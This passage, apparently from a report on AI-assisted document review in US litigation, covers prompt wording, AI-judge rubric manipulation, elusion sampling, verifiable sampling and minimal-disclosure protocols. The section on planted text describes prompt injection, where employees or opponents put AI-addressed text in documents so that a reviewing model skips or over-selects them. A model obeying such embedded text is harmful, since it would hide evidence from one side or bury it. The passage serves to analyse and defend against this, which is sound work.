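Writing prompts more carefully did little to prevent errors. Baumann and colleagues found that a prompt's level of detail and its use of examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that they could explain. They recommend committing to the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results of every combination. Opposing parties could do the same with, say, four prompts, which would leave the holder less freedom to choose among them after seeing the results.

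Instructions can also pass a test that both parties accept and still favor one side. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) examines AI judges that compare two answers using written criteria, and changes only the wording of those criteria. The judge still did well on the benchmark used to approve the criteria, but its preferences shifted in a consistent direction on other material. A survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that the most effective edits looked natural, kept the original criteria and cut accuracy on the targeted material by up to 27.9%. If the heater maker and the family test the maker's prompt on forty invented emails, none of which resembles an uncommented test log, the prompt could pass and still exclude every test log in the collection.

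Other evidence suggests that changes in wording sometimes affect models too little. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria given to a model judging answers to medical questions. If the judge had followed the criteria, it would have reversed every verdict, but it reversed only 16.8% of verdicts on answers written by the Gemma model and 32.2% on those written by LLaMA. The judge may have applied its own standard for a good medical answer. A model is probably less inclined to apply its own standard for which emails belong in a price-fixing case, but parties who spend weeks negotiating whether "contact" should be "agreement" should still check that the change affects the labels.

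Experience also gives some litigants an advantage. A company that is often in court can test new tools on its old reviews. Guha and colleagues imagine such a company discovering that a setting works well on long documents but badly on short chat messages. If the public test collections contained only long documents, the other side might never learn of the weakness. With generative AI, the company could compare dozens of prompts and models the same way without training anything.

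### What examples teach

In TAR, lawyers choose many of the documents that the software learns from, and their choices can teach it the wrong lesson even when every label is accurate. In a well-known case from medicine, researchers trained software to recognise a lung condition on chest X-rays. Many patients with the condition had already received a chest tube, so the software learned to look for the tube and often failed on patients without one.

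The later chapter by Guha and colleagues applies this to a company with documents in several languages. If every responsive training example is in English and every irrelevant one is in French, the software may learn that French documents are never responsive. Each label is correct, so an opponent who checked the labels one by one would find no mistake.

A holder can get a similar effect by combining requests. Suppose Broadcom had asked for everything about Qualcomm's patent filings (100,000 documents) and everything about the JVT (21 documents). If Qualcomm had trained one model for both requests, the JVT emails would have made up about 0.02% of the responsive documents, and the model could have missed all of them and still scored very well. The evidence is mixed. Guha and colleagues acknowledge simulations by Cormack and Grossman in which a method that keeps learning throughout the review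 found most documents on every part of a broad topic.

The party seeking documents can also exploit the training stage. A plaintiff might insist on examples that make the software select too many documents, or write many overlapping requests and refuse to let the party holding the documents combine them, which forces that party to pay for several models.

Generative AI review avoids much of this because it judges each document separately and doesn't learn from labels, so a hundred thousand patent emails cannot affect how it judges 21 others. But lawyers can put sample documents in a prompt, and their choice of samples can mislead the model in a similar way. If the manufacturer's three examples of a price agreement are all signed contracts, the model may give too much weight to whether later documents look like contracts. The plaintiffs can check three examples much more easily than they can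 spot a pattern in thousands of training labels.

### Where to cut and when to stop

A single cut-off for all documents can favour one party if the model is more accurate on some types of document than on others. Guha and colleagues give an example with 800 responsive technical reports and 200 responsive emails, of which the software finds 700 reports and 50 emails. Overall recall is 75%, which many protocols accept, but it is 87.5% for the reports and only 25% for the emails. If people write cautiously in reports and frankly in emails, the holder has met the target while withholding most of the evidence that could hurt it. A lower cut-off for emails would fix this, but someone would first have to measure recall separately for each type.

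A very generous cut-off can also favour the holder, because it buries the useful documents among irrelevant ones. In an antitrust case against airlines, a test sample had suggested that 58% of the documents produced would be responsive. The plaintiffs received 3.5 million documents, and only 16.7% were responsive. Reading the other 2.9 million would take about 73,000 hours at the pace of the human team in the Redgrave study. Plaintiffs with their own AI can now sort that many documents fairly cheaply, so this tactic is probably much less effective than it was.

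In TAR, lawyers stop labelling when the software seems good enough or when few new responsive documents turn up, and stopping too early can miss responsive documents. Guha and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two JVT documents hidden among 1,329 irrelevant emails and online posts. They gave the software one of the two as its starting example and labelled one more document per round. The software confidently classified the other JVT document as irrelevant until about round 400, so a team that stopped after 300 rounds would have missed it even if no one had tampered with the process. They used a very simple model and a single search, and they caution that other systems may behave differently.

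A language model reads every document it receives, so a generative AI review cannot stop too early in the same way. But the lawyers still have to decide when to stop revising the prompt. The manufacturer's lawyers could stop at the first version that reaches 75% recall on the test sample, even if an obvious correction would raise it to 90%. Or they could keep revising a version that works well until they find one that still passes but returns fewer documents. To prevent both, the protocol could require them to use the version with the highest recall among those that meet a minimum precision.

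### Text planted in the documents

A language model receives both its instructions and the document as text, so if the document contains words addressed to an AI, the model may treat them as part of its task. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Planted text can sway an AI judge even if it contains no instruction. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* cites experiments in which adding words from the search query to irrelevant documents led AI judges to rate them as more relevant. This tactic would be more useful for flooding a production with irrelevant documents than for hiding a relevant one. Technology-assisted review (TAR) has related weaknesses. Guha and colleagues describe research in which altered wording or small typing errors reliably caused software to misclassify a text.

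The holder has most of the opportunity because its employees write the documents. They could act before a lawsuit begins and without their lawyers' knowledge. But a business partner or departing employee who expects to sue could also send the company messages designed to make an AI select too much. Some text of this kind is innocent. For example, a company that builds AI products will have thousands of emails containing prompts, and its reviewing model has to judge the emails without following the prompts.

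Several defences exist, though none is reliable enough to use alone. Developers train models to give instructions inside a document less authority than the operator's. The operator can mark clearly where the document starts and ends, remove text that a human reader could not see, and limit the model's output to a label and its reasons. It can also run a separate search for passages that address an AI and send those documents to human reviewers. A neutral expert could run this search for both sides without reading the rest of the collection. The parties should agree on this search before the run, because if planted text keeps a document from the plaintiffs, they will never see the text either.

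### Advocacy, gamesmanship and misconduct

US discovery rules treat deliberate sabotage more severely than carelessness. Courts have found intent where a company deleted thousands of emails to keep them from its opponent, and where a party altered a photograph. Courts can also sanction lawyers for honest mistakes if they failed to make a reasonable inquiry, for example by not searching a database they should have known about. Gamesmanship, such as reading a request in an overly technical way or delivering thousands of pages minutes before a witness testifies, falls between these violations and ordinary advocacy. It is usually intentional, but often no rule punishes it.

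The same prompt could belong in any of these categories, so the family can't tell which from the wording alone. If the heater maker's lawyer believes that "concerns" means worries that somebody expressed, and tells the family so, the prompt is legitimate advocacy, and the family can take the dispute to a judge. It is gamesmanship if the lawyer notices that the wording will exclude the test logs and keeps quiet because the protocol doesn't require disclosure. It is misconduct if the lawyer has read the "thermal event" email and chooses the wording to exclude it.

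Guha and colleagues consider intent "nearly impossible to discern" in the TAR weaknesses they describe, because honest mistakes could cause most of the same problems. To prove intent behind a prompt, the family would need the earlier drafts, the test results and a record of what the lawyers had read. If version four found the "thermal event" email and version five did not, that would look suspicious, but version five might also have removed 50,000 irrelevant documents, which is a good reason to adopt it. The drafts and notes that could settle the question are also the material most likely to count as work product.

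Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of TAR is "possible but preventable". They expect the threat of sanctions to deter deliberate sabotage. They also think many attempts would only partly succeed, because the software may correct itself or a witness may reveal what is missing. In their view, a well-negotiated protocol can also block the easiest methods. They are less confident about gamesmanship, where sanctions rarely apply and mistakes mostly favour the holder. Because nobody knows how often either happens, they consider it too early to say whether courts need new rules.

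Their argument is weaker for generative AI review in one respect. A biased set of training examples only makes errors more likely, and further training may undo the bias. A sentence in a prompt that excludes test logs applies to every test log, and nothing in the process corrects it. But anyone can understand that sentence, so preventing abuse depends much more on whether the seeker, or somebody the seeker trusts, can read the prompt.

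A ban on withholding documents that a party knows to be responsive, like the one in the Tesla order, avoids part of the problem of proving intent. Under such a ban, the family would have to prove that the lawyer had read the "thermal event" email and knew it was responsive, but not why the lawyer chose the word "concern".

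## Checking the result by sampling

Plaintiffs who never see the prompt can still check the result using the documents the AI rejected, called the null set. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set to estimate how many relevant documents the AI missed.

Suppose the manufacturer's AI has marked 100,000 of the million emails as responsive, which leaves 900,000 in the null set. A computer draws 2,401 of those at random, and lawyers read each one and label it responsive or not. If they find 24 responsive emails, the estimated elusion rate is 1%. At that rate, the whole null set contains about 9,000 emails that the plaintiffs have a right to receive but would not get.

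### How many documents to read

If a share p of the null set is responsive, the share in a random sample of n documents will usually differ from it slightly. In about 95% of such samples, the difference is no larger than

e = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This e is the margin of error at 95% confidence. Rearranging the formula gives the sample size:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Nobody knows p before the test, so planners assume p = 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. The formula then simplifies to n = 0.9604 ÷ e². A margin of two percentage points (e = 0.02) requires 2,401 documents, and a margin of five points requires 385. The size of the null set barely affects the sample size. Adjusting for 900,000 documents reduces 2,401 only to 2,395, and the same adjustment for three million emails probably explains the 2,399 documents in MSL's samples.

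These margins are less reassuring when responsive documents are rare. If 3% of the sample is responsive, the actual margin is about 0.7 points, which gives a range of 21,000 to 33,000 missed emails. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, give the example of a survey in which 2% of Canadians believe the earth is flat. A margin of two points would be as large as that estimate.

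The margin on recall is wider still, because only the responsive documents in a sample count toward the estimate. The expert in the Redgrave study read 1,000 documents, but the AI's 88% recall was estimated from the 73 that the expert judged responsive. Cormack and Grossman give a 95% range of 78% to 94%.

### The same elusion rate, very different recall

The *Cerebras* parties capped elusion at 3%, but reviews that meet this limit can differ widely in recall. In a null set of 900,000 emails, an elusion rate of 3% means 27,000 missed responsive emails. If 63,000 of the 100,000 emails that the AI selected are responsive, recall is 63,000 out of 90,000, or 70%. If only 20,000 of them are, recall is 20,000 out of 47,000, or about 43%.

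The plaintiffs can tell these two reviews apart because they receive the 100,000 emails and can sample them to see how many are responsive. They then need only the elusion rate and the size of the null set to estimate recall. They can't make this estimate if the protocol entitles them to the rate but not the size.

A fixed limit also gives the holder a reason to keep testing until the review passes. If the true elusion rate is 3.5%, a sample of 2,401 documents has about a 10% chance of showing 3% or less. A holder that drew five samples and reported only the best would pass about 41% of the time. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes an unintentional version of this problem. Many review teams check their estimated recall after every batch and stop as soon as it reaches the target, so they tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too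 high. In a simple case with a target of 50% and a sample containing ten responsive documents, true recall at that point would average about 45%. A protocol can prevent both problems by setting aside one final sample and requiring the holder to report every test it ran.

### Sampling the whole review

An elusion test covers only what the software rejected. As in the Redgrave study, it cannot detect responsive documents that human reviewers threw out.

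ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses an invented review of five million documents to show how much reviewers' mistakes can affect recall. Human reviewers accept 250,000 documents and reject 750,000, and the software sets aside the other four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are responsive. If everyone assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes, recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the reviewed documents show that 10% of the acceptances and 40% of the rejections were wrong. The review actually found 225,000 of 605,000 responsive documents, so recall is 37%.

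Douglas Forrest, the author, advises plaintiffs, and a 40% error rate among rejected documents is pessimistic. Grossman and Cormack suggest that 10% is more typical, but even at that rate, recall in this example would be only 59%.

In 2018 a federal court in Illinois ordered a test that covers all three groups. The order, Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, came from a magistrate judge, but Maura Grossman wrote it as special master, a neutral expert whom a court appoints. When a holder believes its review is complete, it draws these samples:

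| Where the documents ended up | Documents sampled |
|---|---|
| The review found them responsive | 500 |
| People read them and rejected them | 500 |
| The software excluded them, so nobody read them | 2,000 |

The holder shuffles the 3,000 documents together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer labels each document without knowing which group it came from or how anyone labelled it before. For each group, the holder multiplies the share the lawyer found responsive by the size of the group. The holder then calculates recall from the three totals.

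The opponents receive a table listing every sampled document's label and origin, the recall calculation, and copies of any non-privileged responsive documents that they should already have had. Both sides then discuss whether the review is complete, and the special master decides if they disagree. Gilbert treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review but not as a pass mark, because a few new and important documents matter more than many near-duplicates. A party that uses only human reviewers has to take a similar test, so no one can avoid it by giving up the software.

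The opponents do not see the sampled documents that the lawyer labelled non-responsive, so they can't check those decisions. The order also doesn't test whether the search terms excluded responsive documents. The model protocol that Grossman and Cormack published later does this by adding 1,600 of the excluded documents to the sample. If none of the 1,600 is responsive, they calculate with 95% confidence that at most 0.23% of all the excluded documents are. In a group of 900,000, that could still be about 2,000 documents.

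Other courts have copied the design. According to ACEDS, the court in the passengers' suits against Uber rejected Uber's plan to sample only the null set and ordered the three samples from *Broiler Chicken*. In April 2025 Magistrate Judge Singh did much the same in a case about insulin prices. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that the defendant, Express Scripts, wanted to leave out documents that had been through its quality control. Singh was reluctant to impose an opponent's method but feared "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". These plaintiffs were still negotiating how the review would work, whereas those in *Schulte* asked for error figures that their protocol had not provided for.

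The design suits generative AI review with small changes. The groups would be the emails that the AI selected and the holder produced, the emails that the AI selected but people later removed, the emails that the AI rejected (its null set), and everything that search terms or file-type filters excluded before the AI's review.

### Who labels the sample

The manufacturer's lawyers have an obvious reason to read a doubtful email in an elusion sample as irrelevant, since every one they accept lowers the recall they must report. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, saw signs of this in an Irish lawsuit over the collapse of an insurance company. The testing budget was about €3 million, and experienced barristers did the labelling. For each category of documents, the researchers ran the elusion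 test that the maker of a leading TAR tool recommended, once with the original reviewers and once with different ones. In six categories they also ran a broader test that sampled the documents people had already labelled. The recall estimates for the same tool were often far apart:

| Category | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, other reviewers | Broader test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 73% |
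| 3 | 89% | 98% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 59% |

With the original reviewers, the elusion test gave the higher figure in five of the six categories. Using other reviewers did not reliably help, probably because they also knew that every document in the sample had been rejected. In another category, the request was so vague that reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything in the sample, and the two elusion tests estimated recall at 98% and 100%. The researchers had a stake in the outcome because they were comparing the commercial tool with one that Grossman and Cormack had developed. This is some reason for caution, though the gap in the table is between two tests of the same product.

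Blind labelling removes the easiest way to favour one side, because a lawyer who cannot tell whether an email was produced or withheld doesn't know which answer would help that side. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares reviewers who can tell to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. The labeller should not see the AI's reasons either, since the expert in the Redgrave study changed 16 answers after reading them.

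But blind labelling does not help if the labeller reads the request as narrowly as the prompt does. Suppose 30% of the entries are removed from a labeller's own list of responsive documents, so that recall is 70% by that labeller's judgment. Grossman and Cormack note that an equally competent outsider would probably agree with only about 70% of the original list, and would therefore put recall at 49% or less.

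Disagreement on that scale is normal. The Irish barristers worked in pairs, and some documents went to both members of a pair. Their agreement ranged from 97% in one review to 56% in another, even though they had received the same briefing. In one four-person review, a reviewer was still accepting 97% of documents when two colleagues with similar batches were down to 15% and 3%.

Cormack and Grossman measure disagreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers call responsive divided by the number that at least one does. In earlier studies, the overlap between professional reviewers was only 16% to 35%. Even a single expert who judged the same documents twice had overlaps of 60% to 81%.

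For this reason, the researchers on the Irish case prefer to compare the software with human reviewers rather than set a pass mark. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes how they included blind judgments in the review itself, instead of relying on a test at the end, so that they could compare the software's recall with what a full human review would have achieved. In a simpler version, two independent teams label the same blind sample. One team's labels become the answer key, and the other team is scored against it to show how well competent people do. If the second team reaches 68% recall and the AI reaches 72%, the AI has done at least as well as people would have, although 72% might have failed a fixed target of 75%. This requires a second team of reviewers, and the parties still have to accept the first team's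 reading of the request.

Outside labellers may also not know enough to recognise the email about Dan. Like a neutral drafter, they would depend on the manufacturer for names and code names.

### Ninety emails in 900,000

A random sample can easily miss a small, targeted omission. Suppose that 90 of the emails in the null set would decide the case. Each email in the sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of them, so the chance that a sample of 2,401 contains at least one is

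1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁴⁰¹ ≈ 21%

The sample would contain none of the 90 emails nearly four times out of five. The lawyers would need to read about 29,500 emails to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, which would take over 700 hours at the pace of the human team in the Redgrave study. Hiding all 90 would also hardly affect the figures, because they add only 0.01 percentage points to the elusion rate. Grossman and Cormack conclude that a review that systematically excludes a few different but important documents is deficient whatever its recall.

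The plaintiffs can improve their odds if they have some idea where to look. Suppose they ask for a separate sample from three pricing managers, whose mailboxes hold 20,000 of the rejected emails, including all 90 of the important ones. A sample of just 700 would then have a 96% chance of containing at least one important email. The plaintiffs could also ask for separate samples of short emails or chat messages, where the AI may do worse. But sampling 385 documents from each of ten categories means reading 3,850 documents, and the manufacturer learns from each request what the plaintiffs suspect. The extra work also achieves little if the deal was made in a mailbox that nobody singled out.

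Searching the null set for particular words takes less work than sampling it at random. Grossman and Cormack recommend this when responsive documents are rare and lawyers can guess what the missed ones look like, and they compare it to the way auditors choose which accounts to examine. The plaintiffs might suggest "hold at" or "if we do", and someone would read every hit. The parties could not estimate recall from the results, because the search is not random, but one damaging email would be a specific reason to reopen the review.

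The parties could also plant test documents. Before the run, the plaintiffs or a neutral expert would write 60 emails that clearly fall within the request, and a technician would mix them into the collection. If the AI finds all 60, it probably misses no more than about 6% of emails like them. This works even for emails of a kind that is extremely rare in the real collection, and nobody has to read the null set.

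However, the fakes must resemble the manufacturer's own emails, including the names, dates and reply chains, or the operator may recognise them and make sure the AI gets them right. The technician must also remove every fake before production, so that an invented confession doesn't end up as evidence. And like the invented emails that parties use to try out a prompt, the fakes cover only what their writers thought of.

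### A draw that the other side can repeat

Whoever draws a sample can discard it and draw another. The plaintiffs could insist on choosing the documents themselves, but the collection is on the manufacturer's computers. In August 2026 the parties in *Disney v. Midjourney* agreed on a solution to this problem, which Twigger describes in detail in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*.

Film studios are suing Midjourney because its image generator produces pictures of their characters. They want records of what subscribers typed and what the system made, but there are far too many to hand over. The parties therefore used search terms to group the records by character, and agreed that Midjourney would supply 385 random records from each group, or all of them if the group was smaller.

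To select the records, Midjourney runs each record's identification number through SHA-256, a public function that turns any input into a string of characters that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It sorts the strings and produces the 385 records with the lowest values. It must also give the studios a list of every identification number in the group with its string, and a signed statement that it followed the procedure. The studios can repeat the calculation and confirm that they received the right 385. The list also shows the size of the group, which they need to turn a percentage into a count. If a record they already know about is missing from the list, they can show that the search failed.

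One order covers images that subscribers made privately, and another covers public ones. For the public images, Midjourney first supplies a report of all the matching prompts, and the studios can then request particular images that the sample missed. The news publishers suing OpenAI received much more material, 20 million ChatGPT logs out of tens of billions, but according to Twigger they could not verify how OpenAI had chosen the logs.

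A manufacturer could publish a similar list for its null set without revealing what any email contains. Midjourney's numbers came from a working database, but in a document review the holder usually numbers the documents itself. A dishonest holder could choose numbers that keep the 90 emails out of the sample. To prevent this, the plaintiffs could supply a random number after they receive the list, and both sides would add it to every identification number before running the function.

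A fairly drawn sample can still be too small to give a precise estimate. The parties in *Disney* agreed not to dispute that the samples are representative, although Midjourney may still argue that particular images do not infringe. Twigger warns that if only a few of the records in a group really show the character, a sample of 385 will support only a loose estimate. She cites a document review example from Lilith Bat-Leah of the discovery company Epiq, in which a sample of 383 documents contains only eight relevant ones and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%.

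### How accurate generative AI review is now

The most detailed public evidence is still the Redgrave study of June 2026, along with the reanalysis that Cormack and Grossman published in October. The study's headline recall figures, 88% for aiR and 64% for Relativity's older tool, are not comparable, because people had the final say only over the older tool's selections. Under the same rule for both, Cormack and Grossman found these recall figures:

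| Who makes the final decision | aiR | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97% |

The older tool had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, so the 97% is less impressive than it looks. Producing everything it selected would give the seeker a lot of irrelevant material.

Human review alone is a better comparison, since the first-pass reviewers eventually read the whole collection. Measured against the expert, their recall was about 66%, well below aiR's at its liberal setting, but their precision was higher, at 39% compared with aiR's 29%. At its strict setting, aiR's overlap with the expert was 42%, compared with 32% for the human reviewers. On this material, then, a language model following written instructions agreed with the expert at least as well as the paid reviewers did. Cormack and Grossman call the two comparable. In older studies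 they cite elsewhere, human recall averaged 50% to 59%.

They also tested S-CAL, a machine-learning method that they invented and patented. After learning from 2,000 documents that the first-pass reviewers had labelled, it roughly matched aiR at both settings. Once the documents were in the right format, it needed eight seconds on an ordinary computer. They stand to gain from that result, but it suggests that a holder doesn't need a language model to reach this level of accuracy.

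Others involved have interests too. Redgrave, which gave Cormack and Grossman the data, is a law firm that advises on discovery. Relativity, whose product came out ahead, distributes the study in *Putting Gen AI to the Test* and advertises a 98% cut in review hours. The discovery company Cimplifi helped set up the human baseline and describes itself as a "neutral participant" in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026), a second real-world study, shares two authors with the first, so it is not independent confirmation.

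The Redgrave team blamed aiR's low precision on the small share of responsive documents, about 7%. Cormack and Grossman doubt this, because the best methods in a 2009 public test reached 67% to 88% precision on emails of which at most 1.5% were responsive. That test involved a different task, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The results come from one case and one attempt at writing a prompt. The opioid litigation also received heavy press coverage, so a model may do better on it than on a dispute that wasn't in its training data. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, so nobody else can check how much of the 88% depended on their wording.

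## Proving that nothing was withheld while revealing little else

A random sample can show that a review missed few documents, but it would probably overlook ninety decisive emails among 900,000. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, a 2022 paper by Jinshuo Dong, Jason Hartline and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, describes a procedure that covers every document. Under its assumptions, the party requesting documents receives all the responsive ones, plus the fewest irrelevant ones needed to prove that nothing is missing.

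The procedure, called the critical points protocol, has four goals. It should be correct, meaning that the seeker receives every responsive document whatever the holder does, and minimal, meaning that an honest holder reveals as few irrelevant documents as possible. It should also be efficient enough to run on ordinary computers, and truthful, meaning that the holder cannot gain by misreporting which documents are responsive.

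Besides the holder and the seeker, the protocol needs a court and a trusted third party that receives every document. The third party only does calculations and cannot tell whether a document is responsive. The holder and the seeker can each tell by reading it, and the court settles their disagreements.

### Which documents could still be responsive

Software first turns each document into a point in space, with similar documents close together. A linear classifier then divides the space with a flat boundary and labels every document on one side responsive. The protocol assumes that some such boundary labels every document correctly, but nobody has to know in advance where it lies.

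Let S be the whole collection. Suppose the parties have established that the documents in P are responsive and those in N are not. The consistent classifiers are the ones that get all of these right:

H(P, N) = {h : h(x) = +1 for every x in P, and h(x) = −1 for every x in N}

The leaked documents are those that at least one consistent classifier calls responsive, together with N, which the seeker has already seen:

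Leak(P, N) = {x in S : h(x) = +1 for some h in H(P, N)} ∪ N

Now let A be the documents that the holder reports as responsive. A rejected document is critical if somebody could relabel it as responsive, leave every other label alone, and still find a boundary that fits:

C(A) = {x in S but not in A : x is in Leak(A, all other rejected documents)}

The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The holder gives the third party all the documents and reports which ones are responsive.
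2. If no boundary separates these from the rest, the third party sends the seeker everything and the protocol ends.
3. Otherwise, the third party sends the seeker the reported documents and the critical ones.
4. The seeker labels what it has received, and the court rules wherever the seeker and the holder disagree.
5. The third party uses the settled labels to work out which documents could still be responsive, and sends the seeker those too.

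### Ten documents on a line

Suppose ten documents lie at positions 1 to 10 on a line, and documents 7 to 10 are responsive. A boundary is now a single cut in the line.

If the holder honestly reports 7 to 10, document 6 is critical, because a cut between 5 and 6 would make it responsive without changing any other label. Document 5 is not critical, since no single cut can put 5 and 7 on one side and 6 on the other. The seeker therefore receives documents 6 to 10 and confirms that 6 is irrelevant. Any cut that fits these labels must lie between 6 and 7, so the seeker knows, without reading them, that documents 1 to 5 are irrelevant.

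Other reports turn out worse for the holder:

| Reported as responsive | What happens | What the seeker receives |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 (honest) | 6 is critical, and the seeker confirms that it is irrelevant | 6 to 10 |
| 8 to 10 (hides 7) | 7 is critical, and the seeker and the court call it responsive | All ten |
| 7, 9 and 10 (hides 8) | No cut fits the report | All ten |
| 6 to 10 (reports one too many) | 5 is critical, and the seeker rejects both 5 and 6 | 5 to 10 |
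| None | 1 and 10 are critical, and 10 turns out to be responsive | All ten |

When the holder hides document 7, the seeker has four responsive documents and no confirmed irrelevant ones. A cut below document 1 would fit those labels, so documents 1 to 6 could all be responsive, and the third party has to send them.

### Why the holder should tell the truth

The protocol sends only the documents that remain in doubt, and a false report leaves more of them in doubt. If the holder hides document 7, the protocol sends all ten because of this rule, not as a fine, though it looks like one.

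The proof starts from the fact that the holder cannot keep any responsive document back, so all it can still hope for is to reveal fewer irrelevant ones. Write S₊ for the documents that really are responsive. Whatever the holder reports, the court's rulings ensure that P contains only documents from S₊. Confirming more responsive documents can only rule out boundaries, so the leaked set is smallest when P is all of S₊. Even then it contains every truly critical document:

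Leak(P, N) ⊇ Leak(S₊, N) ⊇ S₊ ∪ C(S₊)

The set on the right is exactly what the seeker receives after an honest report, so no lie can lead to a smaller disclosure.

The protocol is also minimal, because any correct protocol has to reveal the critical documents. Suppose a protocol did not reveal document 6, and a second holder had a collection in which documents 6 to 10 were all responsive. If this holder reported only 7 to 10, the third party could not tell the two collections apart, because it cannot judge document 6, and the seeker would never see that document. The protocol would run exactly as it did for the first holder and leave document 6 hidden, so it would not be correct.

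Labelling a million emails by hand is impractical, so the paper also describes a version for large collections. The parties run the protocol on a sample, the seeker trains a classifier on the documents it receives, and the third party applies that classifier to the rest. If the seeker uses a support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest gap on either side, the classifier is the same as if one honest party had labelled the whole sample. But the proof of completeness doesn't cover emails outside the sample, which are sorted only with the usual accuracy of a trained classifier.

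### How many irrelevant documents it takes

The honest holder in the example reveals only one irrelevant document, but representing real text takes hundreds of dimensions or more, and many documents can then lie along the edge of the irrelevant region. *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 7% of the irrelevant points were critical in simulated data with 100 dimensions. Extra dimensions make it easier to find a perfect boundary, but they also make more documents critical. With as many dimensions as documents, a boundary can usually fit any set of labels, so every rejected document is critical and the seeker sees the whole collection.

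*Verifying Classification with Limited Disclosure* (Bhandari and Shan, 2025) shows that the number of irrelevant documents an honest holder reveals depends heavily on the margin γ, the distance from the nearest document to the classification boundary on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is above 1/3, the holder reveals at most (2 + 2γ) ÷ (3γ − 1) irrelevant documents, however large the collection is. That is 6 documents for a margin of 0.5 and 14 for a margin of 0.4. At 1/3, the worst case grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and below 1/3 it grows exponentially.

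A margin of 1/3 means no document lies within about 19 degrees of the boundary, measured from the centre of the space. The manufacturer's emails would probably not meet that condition, because lawsuits involve many borderline documents.

### From a flat boundary to a prompt

A language model that follows a prompt doesn't divide documents with a flat boundary. Bhandari and Shan therefore extend the protocol to any family of classifiers that the parties agree on, which required changing how it picks critical documents. Suppose every classifier in the family treats an email and its forwarded copy alike. Relabelling only one of them would fit no classifier, so the 2022 protocol would mark neither as critical, and a holder could hide both. The newer version goes through the rejected documents one at a time and sets aside any whose label cannot change alone. Once the email is set aside, the copy's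 label can change alone, so the seeker sees the copy and discovers that the holder hid it.

The size of the disclosure now depends on what Bhandari and Shan call the Leave-One-Out dimension. This is the size of the largest group of documents in which, for each member, some classifier labels that document responsive and the rest of the group irrelevant. An honest holder never reveals more irrelevant documents than this number, and in the worst case any protocol with perfect recall must reveal at least this number minus one.

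If the family includes every prompt anyone could write, this number is the size of the whole collection, and the plaintiffs would have to read everything. Someone could write the prompt "emails about the price deal, and email number 4,711", which singles out one email, and a similar prompt could single out any other.

The parties could instead agree on a list of, say, twenty candidate prompts and record one run of each, since scores can change between runs. Each document in the group needs a different prompt to single it out, so the manufacturer would reveal at most twenty irrelevant emails. This works only if one of the twenty prompts labels every email correctly, but in the Redgrave study, aiR at its liberal setting disagreed with the expert on 169 of 1,000 documents.

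### Trusting the deposit, the third party and the court

*Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* assumes that the holder gives the third party all its documents. The paper argues that this asks less of a lawyer than picking out the responsive ones, because it involves no judgment. A lawyer who left out a manager's mailbox could not explain that the emails seemed irrelevant, but nothing in the protocol would reveal the omission. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) accept the same limit in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. Their method proves that a sample came fairly from a fixed set of files, but not that the set was complete. The manufacturer would therefore have to make the deposit before it applied search terms or removed any file types.

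The third party could be the court system or the company that already hosts the holder's email. Either would hold every trade secret and personnel file in the collection, so a leak or a bribe could do more harm than the lawsuit. In principle, the two sides could replace the third party with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for computing a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. Running a language model over a million emails this way would take far more computation than an ordinary run, so trusted hardware may be a more practical substitute.

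A third party with a language model could judge documents itself, contrary to the 2022 paper's assumption. The seeker might then prefer to send the third party a prompt rather than rely on the holder's labels. Bhandari and Shan warn that a seeker who supplies the classifier could use it to extract secrets, for example by asking for "pricing and future products". In the critical points protocol, the seeker can only label documents it has already received.

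The court might have the hardest job. If the two sides' lawyers disagreed as often as the professional reviewers cited by Cormack and Grossman, they would dispute at least 65 of every 100 documents that either side considered responsive. No judge could rule on thousands of emails, and the proof also treats each ruling as correct. The parties could ask a language model to rule first and let the loser appeal, but even at its strict setting, aiR agreed with the expert only slightly more often than those reviewers agreed with each other.

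These disagreements also put an honest holder at risk. Under the 2022 protocol, if the holder rejects a single responsive document by mistake, the plaintiffs could receive the entire collection.

### Allowing for mistakes

Dong and colleagues' 2024 follow-up no longer requires a perfect boundary or perfect labels. It starts from continuous active learning, a form of TAR in which the software repeatedly retrains on new labels and picks the next batch from the documents that look most likely to be responsive. The software's scores place the documents in each batch on a line, as in the ten-document example, but some responsive documents may now lie among the irrelevant ones.

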